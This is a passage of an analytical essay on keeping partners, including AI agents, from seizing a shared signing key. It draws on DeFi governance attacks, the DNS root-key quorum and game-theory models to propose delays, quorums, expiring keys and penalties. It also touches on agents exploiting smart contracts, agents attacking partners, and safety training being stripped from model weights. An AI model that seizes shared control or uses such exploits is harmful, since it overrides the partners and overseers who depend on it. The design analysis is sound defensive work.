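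Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) reports that Beanstalk's developers shut down voting and paused the system once they learned of the attack, but the attacker had already taken about $77 million of users' money. CertiK puts the total loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. CertiK's total probably includes Beanstalk's own currency, which Beanstalk Farms left out of its figure. Two days after the attack, the developers offered to let the attacker keep 10 percent of the money in return for the other 90 percent, but the attacker already had all of it and so had little reason to accept. Beanstalk reopened on 6 August, 111 days after the attack.

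The motive was gain. The attacker had no share to protect and became a majority holder only for an instant.

The DAO's waiting period came after the theft, while Beanstalk's came before it. Everyone could see that The DAO's money was missing, so they knew they had 27 days to respond. During Beanstalk's 24 hours, people could see only a proposal from someone with few votes. If there had been a delay between the vote and the transfer, they would have seen that one holder suddenly had 79 percent of the votes. Beanstalk could also have counted only the votes that people held when the attacker submitted the proposal, so the votes the attacker later gained with a loan would not have counted.

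Partners in a signing service can't borrow votes from a lending market, but one of them might gain control of another's approval. Suppose any two of A, B and C can replace the key. If C's company asks A's company to look after C's credentials over a weekend, A can replace the key alone until Monday. A quorum protects the partners only if the approvals come from independent decision-makers.

Omniscia, a security firm, had audited Beanstalk before the attack. It blamed a voting flaw that flash loans could exploit, and said that the code in use differed from the code it had checked. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Beanstalk's lead developer disputed Omniscia's account. Partners can learn little from a review about rules changed after it.

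### Takeovers in 2026

Attackers in 2026 could often buy the votes they needed for much less than the value of the assets those votes controlled. The figures below for BONK, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, come from Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M*. The figures for Neutron, a blockchain its developers were winding down, come from Protos' *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*. The figures for Term Labs, a lending project, come from Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026), which briefly summarizes another site's report.

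| Target | Month | Cost of the votes | Value taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| BONK | July | about $8 million | over $21 million |
| Term Labs | August | $951 | about $8.5 million |
| Neutron | September | $20,199 | $9.5 million |

Under these conditions, a buyer who cares only about money will certainly attack. BONK's attacker would have gained about $13 million even if the tokens had become worthless afterwards, and was already selling them. The attacker had broken no rule in the voting software, which led an adviser to another cryptocurrency project to ask whether the system was just working as designed. Partners should therefore define in their agreement what counts as a seizure, rather than rely on the software's rules.

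BONK's voters had about a week to object, and the proposal was easy to read. Its stated purpose was to introduce a new form of governance, but one of its two actions sent 4.4 trillion tokens to an outside address. The attacker voted on the last day, with just enough tokens to reach the quorum. Only six other holders voted, and the transfer went through once voting closed.

A delay can work when somebody is watching. In August 2026 the exchange Binance said that its monitoring had caught a suspicious proposal aimed at another project's $1.2 million treasury, less than 48 hours before it could take effect. *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Binance helped to neutralise the threat. The claim is Binance's own, and the story is good publicity for its security team. Still, BONK's week, with nobody paying attention,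 gave less protection than those two days. How many hours a delay must last is calculated separately, on the assumption that someone will notice and respond.

Neutron's operators missed the chance to stop the vote but froze most of the money. They paused Neutron, and the operators of the Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain, then halted their chain for more than 24 hours. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that the attacker got away with $1.8 million, about a fifth of the total. White says the Cosmos Hub's operators moved about 1.73 million units of its currency from the attacker's wallet to one that several companies control jointly. Protos puts the amount at 1.2 million units.

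The freeze recovered a lot of money but would not have deterred the attacker, who still made nearly 90 times the cost of the votes. To make the attack unprofitable, the operators would have had to stop about 99.8 percent of the money from leaving. The freeze also stopped everyone else from using the Cosmos Hub for a day. A freeze on changes of control in the signing service would be less disruptive, because routine signing could continue.

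A few people with emergency powers can respond faster than a whole community. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* describes how attacks on two projects in 2026, Drift and Kelp, exploited weaknesses in governance more than in code. After the Kelp attack, the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, intervened to help recover assets. But someone could also seize the powers of a council that can override everyone, so its members' credentials belong on the list of routes to control.

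A rescuer may also keep part of what it rescues. In September 2026 somebody withdrew almost 4,000 bitcoin, worth about $320 million, from the Liquid Network and left a message claiming to be a well-meaning security researcher. White records that the taker returned 3,400 bitcoin and kept 600, worth about $48 million. The taker may have first meant to protect the money, steal it or earn a reward, and nobody can tell which from the ledger. If A seized the signing key and said it was protecting the key from B, the partners would learn more from whether A returned the key without conditions than from the reason A gave.

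AI agents could make such rescues and thefts much faster if they can find and exploit flaws without help. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that EVMBench tested 14 agent set-ups on 120 known flaws in smart contracts and concluded that agents struggle more to discover flaws than to repair or exploit them. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 541 real attacks on nine blockchains. Agents work on copies of each ledger as it stood at the time, and their score depends on how much money they can extract. The test also measures whether they can write repairs that block the original attack without blocking legitimate transactions. However, a model may have read about some of these attacks in training, so success on old cases is weaker evidence that it could find a new flaw. If discovery is the main obstacle, the most dangerous time may be just after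 someone else's attack reveals a flaw. The DAO's rescuers moved four days after the theft began, and an agent that could copy an exploit in minutes would leave far less time for a rescue. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a news article, attributes a $4.7 million theft partly to AI tools that helped attackers analyse old code. The attackers of BONK, Term Labs and Neutron did not need to be able to analyse code, because they bought votes.

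### Leaving with a copy

Sun kept the original Steem blockchain after the takeover, but he could not stop its users from leaving with a copy of the ledger. They planned to launch a new blockchain, Hive, on 20 March 2020, 18 days after Sun's side took control. Hive began as a direct copy of Steem with a few small upgrades, according to The Block's *Steem community plans hard fork to expel Justin Sun’s Steemit* (2020).

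Copying a ledger also reduced what The DAO's thief gained. Most people adopted Ethereum's hard fork, which created a version of the ledger on which the thief owned none of the stolen money. Some refused and continued the old ledger as Ethereum Classic, where the thief still had the stolen coins. The foundation behind Ethereum backed the new version but did not object to others running the old one (Buterin 2016, *Onward from the Hard Fork*). By September 2016, Fortune put the thief's holdings on Ethereum Classic at around $7 million, compared with about $60 million at the time of the theft.

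Whoever makes the copy decides who is included. Hive's founders carried over Steem's accounts but left out Steemit's large stake. Steem's new witnesses then froze some accounts in connection with the split, continuing a dispute that had begun when one group froze another's tokens. The witnesses accused the founders of also excluding ordinary users who had supported Steemit's witnesses, and in *Steem Consensus Witness Statement* they invited owners of frozen accounts to appeal to a community vote. If B's company moved the signing service's customers to a new key, A and C would need to know in advance whether they would have a share in it.

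The signing service is harder to leave than a ledger, because even if B left with a copy of the key, A could still sign its own code. Giving every partner a full copy would also let each one sign alone, which the quorum is meant to prevent. Customers could leave, as Steem's users did, only if their devices held a spare key and could stop accepting the original key without A's permission.

Users of a strait or a pipeline can build another route only slowly, if at all. Partners cannot copy a legal right, such as an exclusive licence, because a court or regulator decides who holds it. Partners who share any of these assets cannot leave with a copy, so they have to prevent a seizure or reverse it.

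## Making seizure slower, harder to do alone and reversible

The signing service is unsafe because A can finish a lockout in half an hour while the others need 28 hours to undo it. The partners can change this without knowing each other's motives by building a system in which no partner can take control quickly, alone, or for long. With three partners and a fifth of the value lost in a fight, a design has to either lower π from 0.98 to about 0.417 or change the arrangement so that a higher π is safe.

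### A waiting time that the others can use

An enforced delay is a waiting period that the system imposes between an order to change control and the change itself. Suppose A orders the service to revoke B's access. The service alerts everyone immediately but waits D hours before acting, and B or C can cancel the order during that time.

The race model extends easily to this case. Let s be the average time to seize and c the average time to contain, as before. The chance that the others still haven't responded after D hours is e^(−D/c). If they haven't, the original race begins, and A wins it with probability c/(s + c). So

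π = e^(−D/c) × c/(s + c).

This formula is a derivation made here, like the quorum condition further on, and neither is a published result. With s = 0.5 hours, c = 28 hours and d = 0.2, it gives these delays:

| | Highest safe π | Shortest safe delay |
|---|---|---|
| Two partners | 0.625 | 13 hours |
| Two partners whose estimates of what sharing is worth differ slightly | 0.563 | 16 hours |
| Three partners | 0.417 | 24 hours |
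| Four partners | 0.313 | 32 hours |

A delay also weakens the motive to pre-empt. If B sees A's order waiting, B can cancel it, whereas a counter-seizure would have to wait too. B also has time to find out whether an alarm is false.

The 13-hour figure depends heavily on the assumption that response times follow an exponential distribution, under which 37 percent of responses finish within 13 hours even though the average is 28. If every response took exactly 28 hours, a 13-hour delay would stop no seizures, and the partners would need a delay of more than 27.5 hours. Drills are a better guide. For three partners, the responders should finish before A in at least 58 percent of staged lockouts with the delay switched on. Partners who have run only a few drills should set the delay longer than their slowest response.

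A can also choose when the delay starts. If A gives the order at six on a Friday evening and nobody checks until eight on Monday morning, 62 hours of the delay have already passed. The partners could count only the hours when somebody is on duty.

A delay doesn't help if nobody is watching, as Beanstalk's users found. If there is an 80 percent chance that someone is watching, and an unwatched seizure always succeeds, two partners need a delay of about 17 hours and three need 36. If the chance is 50 percent, no delay is long enough for three partners, because A succeeds at least half the time.

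The internet's naming system has a delay of this kind. The Domain Name System turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and signatures let software check that the answers are genuine. These signatures ultimately depend on one key, the key signing key (KSK) for the root zone, the top level of the system. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, has been replacing this key. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) explains that most resolvers, the programs that look up names for users, start a timer when they notice a new key. Slides from DNS-OARC, a group for people who run the system, show that the new key appeared on 11 January 2025 and that these resolvers should have trusted it from 10 February, 30 days later. Someone who stole the old key and used it to introduce a new one would face the same wait.

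But the wait applies to only one way of receiving the key. Most users receive it in a software update, according to DNS-OARC, and the resolver program Unbound included it in August 2024, five months before it appeared in the root zone. In the signing service, the delay would have to cover every way of gaining control, including restoring a backup, changing the server's clock and shortening the delay itself. Something that A cannot reprogram alone, such as a sealed hardware module, would have to enforce the delay.

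A delay can also hinder emergency repairs. If an intruder copied the signing key on Monday morning, a 24-hour wait would leave the intruder free to sign malicious updates until Tuesday. The partners can allow some actions immediately, such as a freeze that stops everyone, including the partner that orders it, from signing. They could then resume signing with a replacement key that had completed its waiting period before the emergency. In Kühne's *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, Kim Davies, who is responsible for the root key at ICANN, considers such a standby key but warns that it would have to be stored separately, so that one disaster could not destroy both keys, and that securing a second site would be expensive.

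### Requiring several partners to act together

A quorum makes a seizure impossible for one partner alone. Suppose k of n equal partners must act together to take control, and they would divide what they take equally. Each conspirator can expect π(1 − d)/k, compared with 1/n from sharing. Sharing is therefore stable if

π(1 − d) ≤ k/n.

With k = 1, this is the earlier condition for partners who can act alone. The table uses three partners and d = 0.2. Its last column assumes that each partner is unavailable 5 percent of the time, independently of the others.

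| Approvals needed | Highest safe π | Fewest partners that can block | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.417 | 3 | 0.01% |
| Two | 0.833 | 2 | 0.7% |
| Three | No limit | 1 | 14% |

If all three partners must approve, nobody can be locked out without their consent, but any partner can block every change. For example, one partner could refuse to replace a stolen key until the others gave it a larger share. Requiring only two approvals avoids this and doubles the safe π to 0.833, but that is still below the service's 0.98, so any two partners would gain by expelling the third.

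Unequal shares weaken a quorum because the two partners with the smallest shares give up the least and so are the easiest to tempt. If the shares are 50, 30 and 20 percent, those two receive half the value between them, and the highest safe π drops to 0.625.

A quorum can also make a conspiracy more attractive. Without a quorum, A and B might expel C and then fight each other. If the second fight destroyed another fifth of the value, each would end up with about 0.31 on average, less than the third it had at the start. But if the service still requires two approvals after C is expelled, neither A nor B can expel the other, so each expects 0.39 from the conspiracy. Jervis's doubt that conquerors can trust one another is therefore less reassuring when a quorum protects them from each other.

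The condition assumes that the k approvals are independent decisions. If two partners run on the same model, an argument or malicious file that works on one may also work on the other.

### How the root key's quorum works

The root key shows how a quorum works in practice. ICANN's affiliate PTI, which performs the IANA functions, keeps the key. Verisign holds the working keys that sign the root zone from day to day. The root key signs those working keys, usually at four public ceremonies a year, each covering three months, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*.

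The DNS root zone's key-signing key is kept in tamper-resistant hardware modules that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if someone interferes with them, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of seven crypto officers must be present to activate a module. The officers come from separate organisations and cannot be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists seven officers for each of two sites, in California and Virginia, and seven more people who hold shares of the key that protects the backups. Five of those seven shares can rebuild that key.

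The officers can't use the root key by themselves. They hold keys to deposit boxes, but everything needed to activate the modules stays inside PTI's buildings. PTI can't use the root key without the officers either, so a seizure would normally take insiders from several organisations. The PIN on the officers' smartcards adds almost no protection, because IANA requires the same PIN for every card and prints it in the policy.

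Under the quorum condition, which covers only money, these officers look easy to bribe because they have no share of any income to lose. But taking a bribe would also risk their reputations, and IANA broadcasts the ceremonies live. IANA (2026) reports a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions, which is good evidence that people follow the procedures but weaker evidence about what they would do for a large bribe.

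Kühne's article records that four officers handed their credentials to IANA staff for the April 2020 ceremony, during the pandemic. Only three are needed to activate the key, so for a time the operator's own staff held enough credentials to do so without any outsider in the room. The officers took part remotely, so they could watch but not physically withhold a card. Partners in a signing service should decide in advance who may stand in for an absent approver, and should rule out the other partners.

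A ceremony takes an afternoon, and PTI must be able to arrange one with 30 days' notice, which would be far too slow for signing updates. The signing service could copy the division between the two kinds of key. Any partner could sign updates with a working key, and the quorum would be required only to replace or renew that key.

### A second copy of the service

A second, independently run signing service reduces what A gains by seizing the first. Let v be the fraction of the value that A would still hold after customers had moved. Sharing is stable if

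nπv(1 − d) ≤ k.

Without a quorum, and with π at 0.98, v must be below about 0.64 for two partners and 0.42 for three. With three partners, the second service would therefore have to keep at least 58 percent of the value out of A's hands. The partners can estimate how much it would keep from A by switching some customers to it for a day.

The second copy does little to protect devices against malicious code. If devices accept updates from either service, an attacker has to control both to cut customers off but only one to install its own code. An attacker with an independent 30 percent chance of seizing each service has a 9 percent chance of seizing both and a 51 percent chance of seizing at least one. Devices could instead require signatures from two of three services, so that no single service could install code or block it.

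Copies may also fail together. When a safe jammed before the ceremony of February 2020, Davies (2020) pointed out in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* that ICANN had a complete replica of the facility, in Virginia. The replica was a sensible fallback for a jammed safe, but it could not solve the pandemic's travel problems two months later because both sites were in the United States. Davies also notes in Kühne's article that adding sites would create more places to defend and leave each one idle for longer, giving intruders more opportunity to tamper with it unseen.

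For AI partners, a shared model is the obvious common weakness. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) recommends that infrastructure operators keep the ability to run their systems manually or with older technology, even if it is less efficient and costs money to maintain. Similarly, a small team of people with an offline key could sign urgent security fixes for a few days while the partners dealt with a lockout.

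### Control that runs out

The partners can also make each working key expire after a short time. If A seizes a key, A's control ends when the key expires, unless the others renew it. This lowers v, which here is the share of the partnership's remaining income that A can collect before the key expires. If the partners expect to work together for another two years and keys last three months, v is at most an eighth, far below the 0.42 threshold for three partners.

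If the partnership had only six months left, the same three months would be half of the remaining time, which is too much, so the terms have to get shorter as the partnership nears its end. Chupilkin's experiment suggests that a fixed end date is dangerous anyway. The partners could renew each key well before it expires, so that no ordinary expiry looks like the end of the arrangement.

Expiry works only if A cannot renew its own key and devices reject expired keys. The DNS root zone meets the first requirement because Verisign holds the working keys and a separate organisation, PTI, signs them. IANA's policy limits each of these signatures to 21 days and forbids any that expire more than 180 days ahead. If PTI stopped renewing them, Verisign's control would normally end within 180 days.

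However, short terms make the service depend on regular renewal. In April 2020 nobody knew when officers could travel again, so ICANN produced nine months of signatures instead of three. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* lists working keys for three quarters, the last ending in March 2021. IANA had revised its policy 16 days before the ceremony to allow for extra signatures. Under the present policy, PTI holds such signatures and releases them as their dates approach. The partners could store and release renewals in the same way, which would keep the service running through an interruption without giving anyone nine months of control at once. They would then also have to protect the unreleased renewals.

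Short key terms and customers who can leave quickly both do little to deter an attacker that needs the key only once. Telling A long in advance that its key won't be renewed could even encourage A to use it, because those with short-lived access do best to strike early.

### Rehearsing recovery

Rehearsal shortens containment, which lowers π. If rehearsal cut containment from 28 hours to 6, π would fall only from 0.98 to 0.92. But if the partners could also win the service back half the time after losing the race, π would be 0.46, which is low enough to be safe for two partners but not for three. Quick recovery also reduces the value of a seizure, because A collects income only until the others recover the service.

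People tend to underestimate steps they have never tried. After the safe jammed in February 2020, those present expected the drilling to be "a matter of a few hours", a participant recalls in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). It took about 20 hours over two days, partly because the drilling set off the lock's defences, and the ceremony was held three days late. ICANN had planned for this kind of failure but had never faced one.

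Preparing a reversal in advance also saves time. ICANN switched to the new root key on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that the change went to plan, although some systems had problems. ICANN does not intend to revoke the old key until 11 January 2027. Log titles from IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63*, held in November, indicate that the participants signed separate sets of keys for going ahead, staying at the current stage and going back. None of these options would then require reassembling the officers.

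The partners could also sign an instruction that restores shared access and leave it with an outsider. The instruction should not give B sole control, because it could then be used to seize the chokepoint. The outsider's copy would need its own quorum. Recovery tools that only the current key holder can use are worse than none, because they protect an attacker who has taken the key.

Recovery also has to reach the users. In 2025, an officer writing for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America, cited a Verisign study in reporting that about 90 percent of resolvers had accepted the new root key, some months after it became public. If a tenth of the signing service's devices missed a replacement key, their owners would still depend on A, so drills should measure how many devices switch as well as how many hours the switch takes. ICANN also has a written procedure for theft or loss of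 the root key, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), but a written plan can't establish how many users would miss a new key.

### Combining features and comparing their costs

Features can do much more together than their separate effects suggest. The table shows the shortest safe delay for three partners with d = 0.2 and a half-hour seizure.

| | Containment takes 28 hours | Containment takes 6 hours |
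|---|---|---|
| **One partner can act alone** | 24 hours | 4.8 hours |
| **Two of three must act** | 4.6 hours | 37 minutes |

Adding a two-of-three quorum to a delay cuts the necessary wait from 24 hours to less than five. Faster containment barely lowers π by itself, but it makes each hour of delay more effective, so it cuts the wait by almost as much as the quorum does.

The 4.6-hour figure is optimistic in two ways. If A and B conspire, only C can respond, and if C alone takes twice as long, 56 hours on average, the delay must be 9.7 hours. If responses reliably take 28 hours instead of varying as the model assumes, the delay must be at least 27.5 hours to be safe, even with a quorum.

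Because features interact, a designer should compare the costs of whole combinations that meet the condition, counting the harm each feature does as well as the price of running it. The yearly cost of each hour of delay is mainly the number of emergencies a year multiplied by the loss per hour of waiting.

Suppose a quorum costs $40,000 a year in staff time and missed approvals, rehearsals that cut containment time to 6 hours cost $60,000, and a second service that would take 60 percent of the value costs $300,000. These prices are invented. The table gives the annual cost of each combination for losses of $5,000 and $50,000 per hour of delay, if the partners expect one emergency a year.

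| Combination | $5,000 an hour | $50,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour delay | $120,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Quorum and 4.6-hour delay | $63,000 | $270,000 |
| Rehearsals and 4.8-hour delay | $84,000 | $299,000 |
| Quorum, rehearsals and 37-minute delay | $103,000 | $131,000 |
| Second service | $300,000 | $300,000 |

When waiting does little harm, the partners should choose the quorum and the longer delay. When waiting does a lot of harm, they should add rehearsals as well, and a 24-hour delay becomes the worst choice even though it needs no other feature. A spare key that has already completed its waiting period could change this ranking again, because fewer emergencies would have to wait.

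All five combinations barely meet the condition, so a better model or a slow response could make any of them unsafe. The designer should repeat the comparison with a lower target for π and with the slowest response seen in drills.

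## Making restraint credible

If the partners do not agree on enough delays, quorums and spare keys to bring π down to a safe level, they can try to change what each partner expects of the others, or what it would lose by seizing the key.

### Giving up the means to attack

A partner could reassure the others by giving up its power to cancel their access. Baliga and Sjöström describe a model of this choice based on a 1997 article by the political scientist Andrew Kydd. Each player first decides whether to mobilise, which does not itself reduce its payoff. Each then sees what the other decided, and only a player that has mobilised can attack.

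A sure attacker always mobilises. A mobilised security-seeker attacks only if its opponent has also mobilised, because otherwise it has nothing to fear. Disarming therefore makes a player safe from every security-seeker but leaves it exposed to a sure attacker. If sure attackers are rare enough, the security-seekers most reluctant to attack will accept this risk and disarm, which stops the cascade of fear.

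In the earlier example of the Hobbesian trap, only 1 percent of partners were sure attackers, but everyone attacked. Adding Kydd's first step gives an equilibrium in which more than 98 percent of partners give up the power to attack. The chance that two partners end up in a contest falls from 100 percent to about 2 percent. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from sure attackers, which don't disarm.

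Any partner that keeps the power then looks hostile. In this equilibrium, about 60 percent of the partners that keep it are sure attackers. In the model, players have no innocent reason to mobilise, but in practice A might want to be able to cancel B's credentials in case an intruder hijacks B. The partners could use an emergency freeze for that instead.

B also has to be able to confirm that A has disarmed. B can check that the servers now reject A's command to cancel an account, but it will find it much harder to establish that A has no other way in, such as a forgotten administrator account or a flaw that only A has found. If A could restore its old permissions in a minute, giving them up would offer little protection against a four-minute lockout.

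### What messages can do

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found that unenforceable promises can sometimes prevent an arms race that would otherwise be certain, even though a party set on attacking would make the same promises.

Messages can help because a sure attacker only wants to persuade its opponent to hold back, while a security-seeker also wants to learn what its opponent will do so that it can do the same. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström describe, the security-seekers most reluctant to attack send a friendly message and share if they receive one in return. Sure attackers also send a friendly message but attack anyway. Security-seekers more easily frightened into attacking send a tough message, which helps them match what the opponent does.

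The tough messages keep the cascade from spreading. Suppose that in the earlier example every security-seeker with a cost below 0.12, about a tenth of all partners, sends a tough message. Only 1.1 percent of the partners that send a friendly message are then sure attackers. The others would attack only if they thought the chance of being attacked was above 10 percent, so the cascade stops. Whether partners would sort themselves this way depends on the payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström found that if sure attackers are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which the probability of an arms race is close to zero.

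Talk cannot bring peace if every security-seeker would lose little by attacking, because then none is reluctant enough to attack that it would trust a friendly message. Talk also fails if the players treat messages as meaningless, which is also an equilibrium. Even where talk usually works, a friendly message may come from a player who is certain to attack. Xenophon records that the leader of a Greek army in Persia met the Persian commander to end their mutual suspicion. The Persian replied warmly, invited the Greek generals to his tent and had them seized and killed.

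Unfriendly statements can be informative too. A state that believes another is hostile may arm, look for allies or strike first, so admitting hostility is risky. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) models crisis bargaining with these responses and finds that adversaries' statements can change what states believe about each other's intentions, even when making them carries no direct penalty.

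It is still unclear whether AI agents respond to what a message says, because almost all of the drop in attacks in Chupilkin's experiment occurred before the agents had read any messages.

### A treaty that binds only if everyone signs

If the partners can make a binding agreement, how they negotiate it affects the risk of a fight and how they divide the service. In one of two procedures that Baliga and Sjöström compare, A makes an offer that B must accept or reject, and rejection means war. A low offer leaves more for A, but a B that doesn't mind fighting may reject it. In the example of the Hobbesian trap, A's best choice is to offer B about a fifth of the service. B accepts because fighting would be worth no more to it, but it would have a strong reason to seize the key if enforcement lapsed.

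In the other procedure, a mediator drafts a treaty that gives both players equal shares. They decide at the same time whether to sign, and the treaty binds them only if both do. If either refuses, both attack because each expects the other to. Even a sure attacker therefore prefers to sign, because a half share is worth 0.5 and a contest about 0.2. A partner that would never attack would weaken the treaty, because a sure attacker could refuse to sign and then exploit that partner.

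The partners need to sign their agreement before anyone can attack. Baliga and Sjöström note that a treaty may come too late if one side can launch a surprise attack during the negotiations. The safest time is before the partners create the signing key.

A mediator also can't guarantee peace if a partner's strength is secret. Suppose each side would lose 0.1 of the service's value by fighting, and A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is strong and would win 80 percent of the time. Otherwise B is weak and would win 40 percent of the time. A strong B won't sign for less than 0.7 of the service, and a weak B will claim to be strong to get the same share. But A expects 0.38 from fighting, so it won't settle for the remaining 0.3. By Baliga and Sjöström's formula, every negotiating procedure leaves at least an 11 percent chance of a fight, even without a first-strike advantage. Staged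 lockouts before negotiations would reduce this risk.

In these models, signing the treaty makes an attack impossible. A contract between two software companies doesn't, because A could lock B out long before a court acted. A sealed hardware module could keep the service from starting until every partner had signed the rules, and then block any change of control that broke them. Without something like this, the treaty deters an attack only as much as the penalty for breaking it does.

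### Penalties and doubtful evidence

Suppose a partner whose seizure fails must pay a penalty s, measured as a fraction of the service's value. Seizing is then worth π(1−d) − (1−π)s, and two equal partners can share safely if

π(1−d) − (1−π)s ≤ 0.5.

This extends the earlier condition and is not a published result. With π = 0.75 and d = 0.2, the penalty must be at least 0.4. If the others can identify the culprit only half the time, the penalty must be at least 0.8, because only half of the failed attempts lead to a penalty. The table shows the smallest penalty that works for other values of π, with d = 0.2.

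| π | Two partners, culprit always identified | Two partners, identified half the time | Three partners, culprit always identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.07 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 0.98 | 14.2 | 28.4 | 22.5 |

A penalty for failure can make up for containment that is slightly too slow. It barely helps at the signing service's π of 0.98, where A would incur the penalty only one time in fifty. A company that had to pay 14 times the value of the service might go bankrupt.

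With two partners, B knows that a lockout came from A unless an outsider has stolen A's credentials, but with a third partner, C, B has to decide which of them to blame. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies this problem with several potential attackers and one defender. The defender's evidence may point to the wrong attacker, miss an attack, or suggest one that never happened. The defender gains by retaliating against the guilty party and loses by retaliating against an innocent one.

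When one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the others become bolder, because their attacks are more likely to be blamed on it. Suppose B finds signs of an attempted lockout that could have come from either A or C. B puts the chance that A did it at 50 percent if both were equally likely to attack, but at only 25 percent if C was three times as likely. If B punishes only when it is at least 40 percent sure, A can attack in the second case without much fear of punishment. B would therefore be making a mistake if it responded to a more aggressive C only by watching C more closely.

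This effect doesn't reinforce itself as fear does in the Hobbesian trap. If every attacker became twice as aggressive, the defender would suspect each one at least as much as before, and so would retaliate at least as readily. Baliga and colleagues show that their model has only one equilibrium.

Better evidence can weaken deterrence. Suppose B punishes A whenever the log shows that someone used A's credential, which makes B 80 percent sure that A is guilty. A new forensic test then divides these cases into some where B is 95 percent sure and others where it is 60 percent sure. If B acts only when it is at least 70 percent sure, it now lets about a third of A's detected attacks go unpunished. Reducing false alarms always helps deterrence, but detecting more attacks can weaken it if the culprits behind the additional attacks are especially hard to identify, because the defender then becomes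 more hesitant to act on the evidence it already had.

In a 2019 draft, Baliga and colleagues describe how badly attribution can go wrong. In 1998 the United States traced a series of intrusions into military computers to Abu Dhabi and suspected Iraq. It sent a strike team, which found a room full of servers that the real attackers had used as a relay. The attackers were two sixteen-year-olds in San Francisco and an eighteen-year-old Israeli. Attackers also leave false trails on purpose. American officials say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the draft's model, attackers imitate those that are already suspect and whose attacks are easy to trace.

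Doubt about who is responsible can also prevent any punishment. In the early 2000s, hackers stole helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from American military networks. The United States did not retaliate because it could not be sure who had done it, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*.

A defender can deter more attacks by committing in advance to how it will respond to each kind of evidence. Baliga and colleagues find that it should not promise harsher punishment in every case, because some evidence becomes less reliable as real attacks become rarer. The defender should aim the extra punishment at attackers that are easy to identify and likely to be deterred, even if others are more aggressive. Partners in a signing service could write such a rule into their agreement and let an outsider apply it. They could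 also make each company liable for whatever its agent does, so that nobody has to prove the company ordered the seizure.

### Restraint by a partner about to become dominant

A large upgrade can make B so strong that A would rather fight before the upgrade arrives. B would then benefit from convincing A that it will keep sharing afterwards. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could give a similar assurance to rivals that expect powerful AI to make it dominant. Two difficulties are that the gains from dominance may dwarf any penalty that seems large today, and that a country's aims may change once it has the power. B's company could likewise replace B's instructions, or be sold to an owner with other plans.

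B can't prove its good intentions just by spending money. In the earlier example, the upgrade would let B secure 0.64 of the service's value by fighting. Suppose B's company first spends 0.1 on an independent audit to reassure A. After the upgrade, that money is spent whether or not B seizes the service, so B still compares 0.64 from seizing with 0.5 from sharing. An aggressive B would therefore pay for the audit, wait and then seize. Patell and Guest find that neither spending now nor a fixed expense later distinguishes a restrained country from an aggressive one, since the aggressive country has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack.

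B needs to face a penalty that depends on what it does after the upgrade. If its company leaves a deposit worth at least 0.14 with an outsider and forfeits it when B seizes the key, B no longer gains by doing so. A can then expect a half share if it waits, which is better than the 0.40 it could get by fighting now.

Patell and Guest identify three problems with such deposits. If the holder returns the deposit on a fixed date, B can wait until the day after. A deposit that deters B today may be too small once the stakes have grown. And a much stronger B might be able to steal it back. They suggest depositing something the owner can keep using, such as AI chips located in another country but accessible remotely. Similarly, B's company could run some of its other business on servers that an outsider can switch off. The outsider could then hold the deposit indefinitely and switch off the servers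 at the first sign of a seizure.

A penalty can also be automatic. Patell and Guest cite as a precedent the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. They also imagine a switch that cuts power to a country's military data centres if that country strikes first. The larger the automatic penalty, the more damage a false trigger could do. If the signing service locked itself for a week whenever a lockout appeared in the log, C could forge a log entry to stop everyone from working.

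Another approach is to make dominance impossible to exploit, for instance by training AI systems to refuse to help attack other countries. Patell and Guest acknowledge that nobody can yet do this reliably. Anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply undo such training, so a country would have to show that it had not altered the model since the last inspection. It would also have to show that it had no secret models and that its approved models would not help build unrestricted successors. B's company would have the same problem showing that the agent A tested is the only one it will use.

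Rules about simple facts are easier to enforce than rules about intentions. Patell and Guest point out that a weapon that must stay outside an area only has to determine where it is, while one that must not strike first has to determine who started a war. For the signing service, "two partners must approve every change of control" is a much better rule than "no partner may attempt a lockout".

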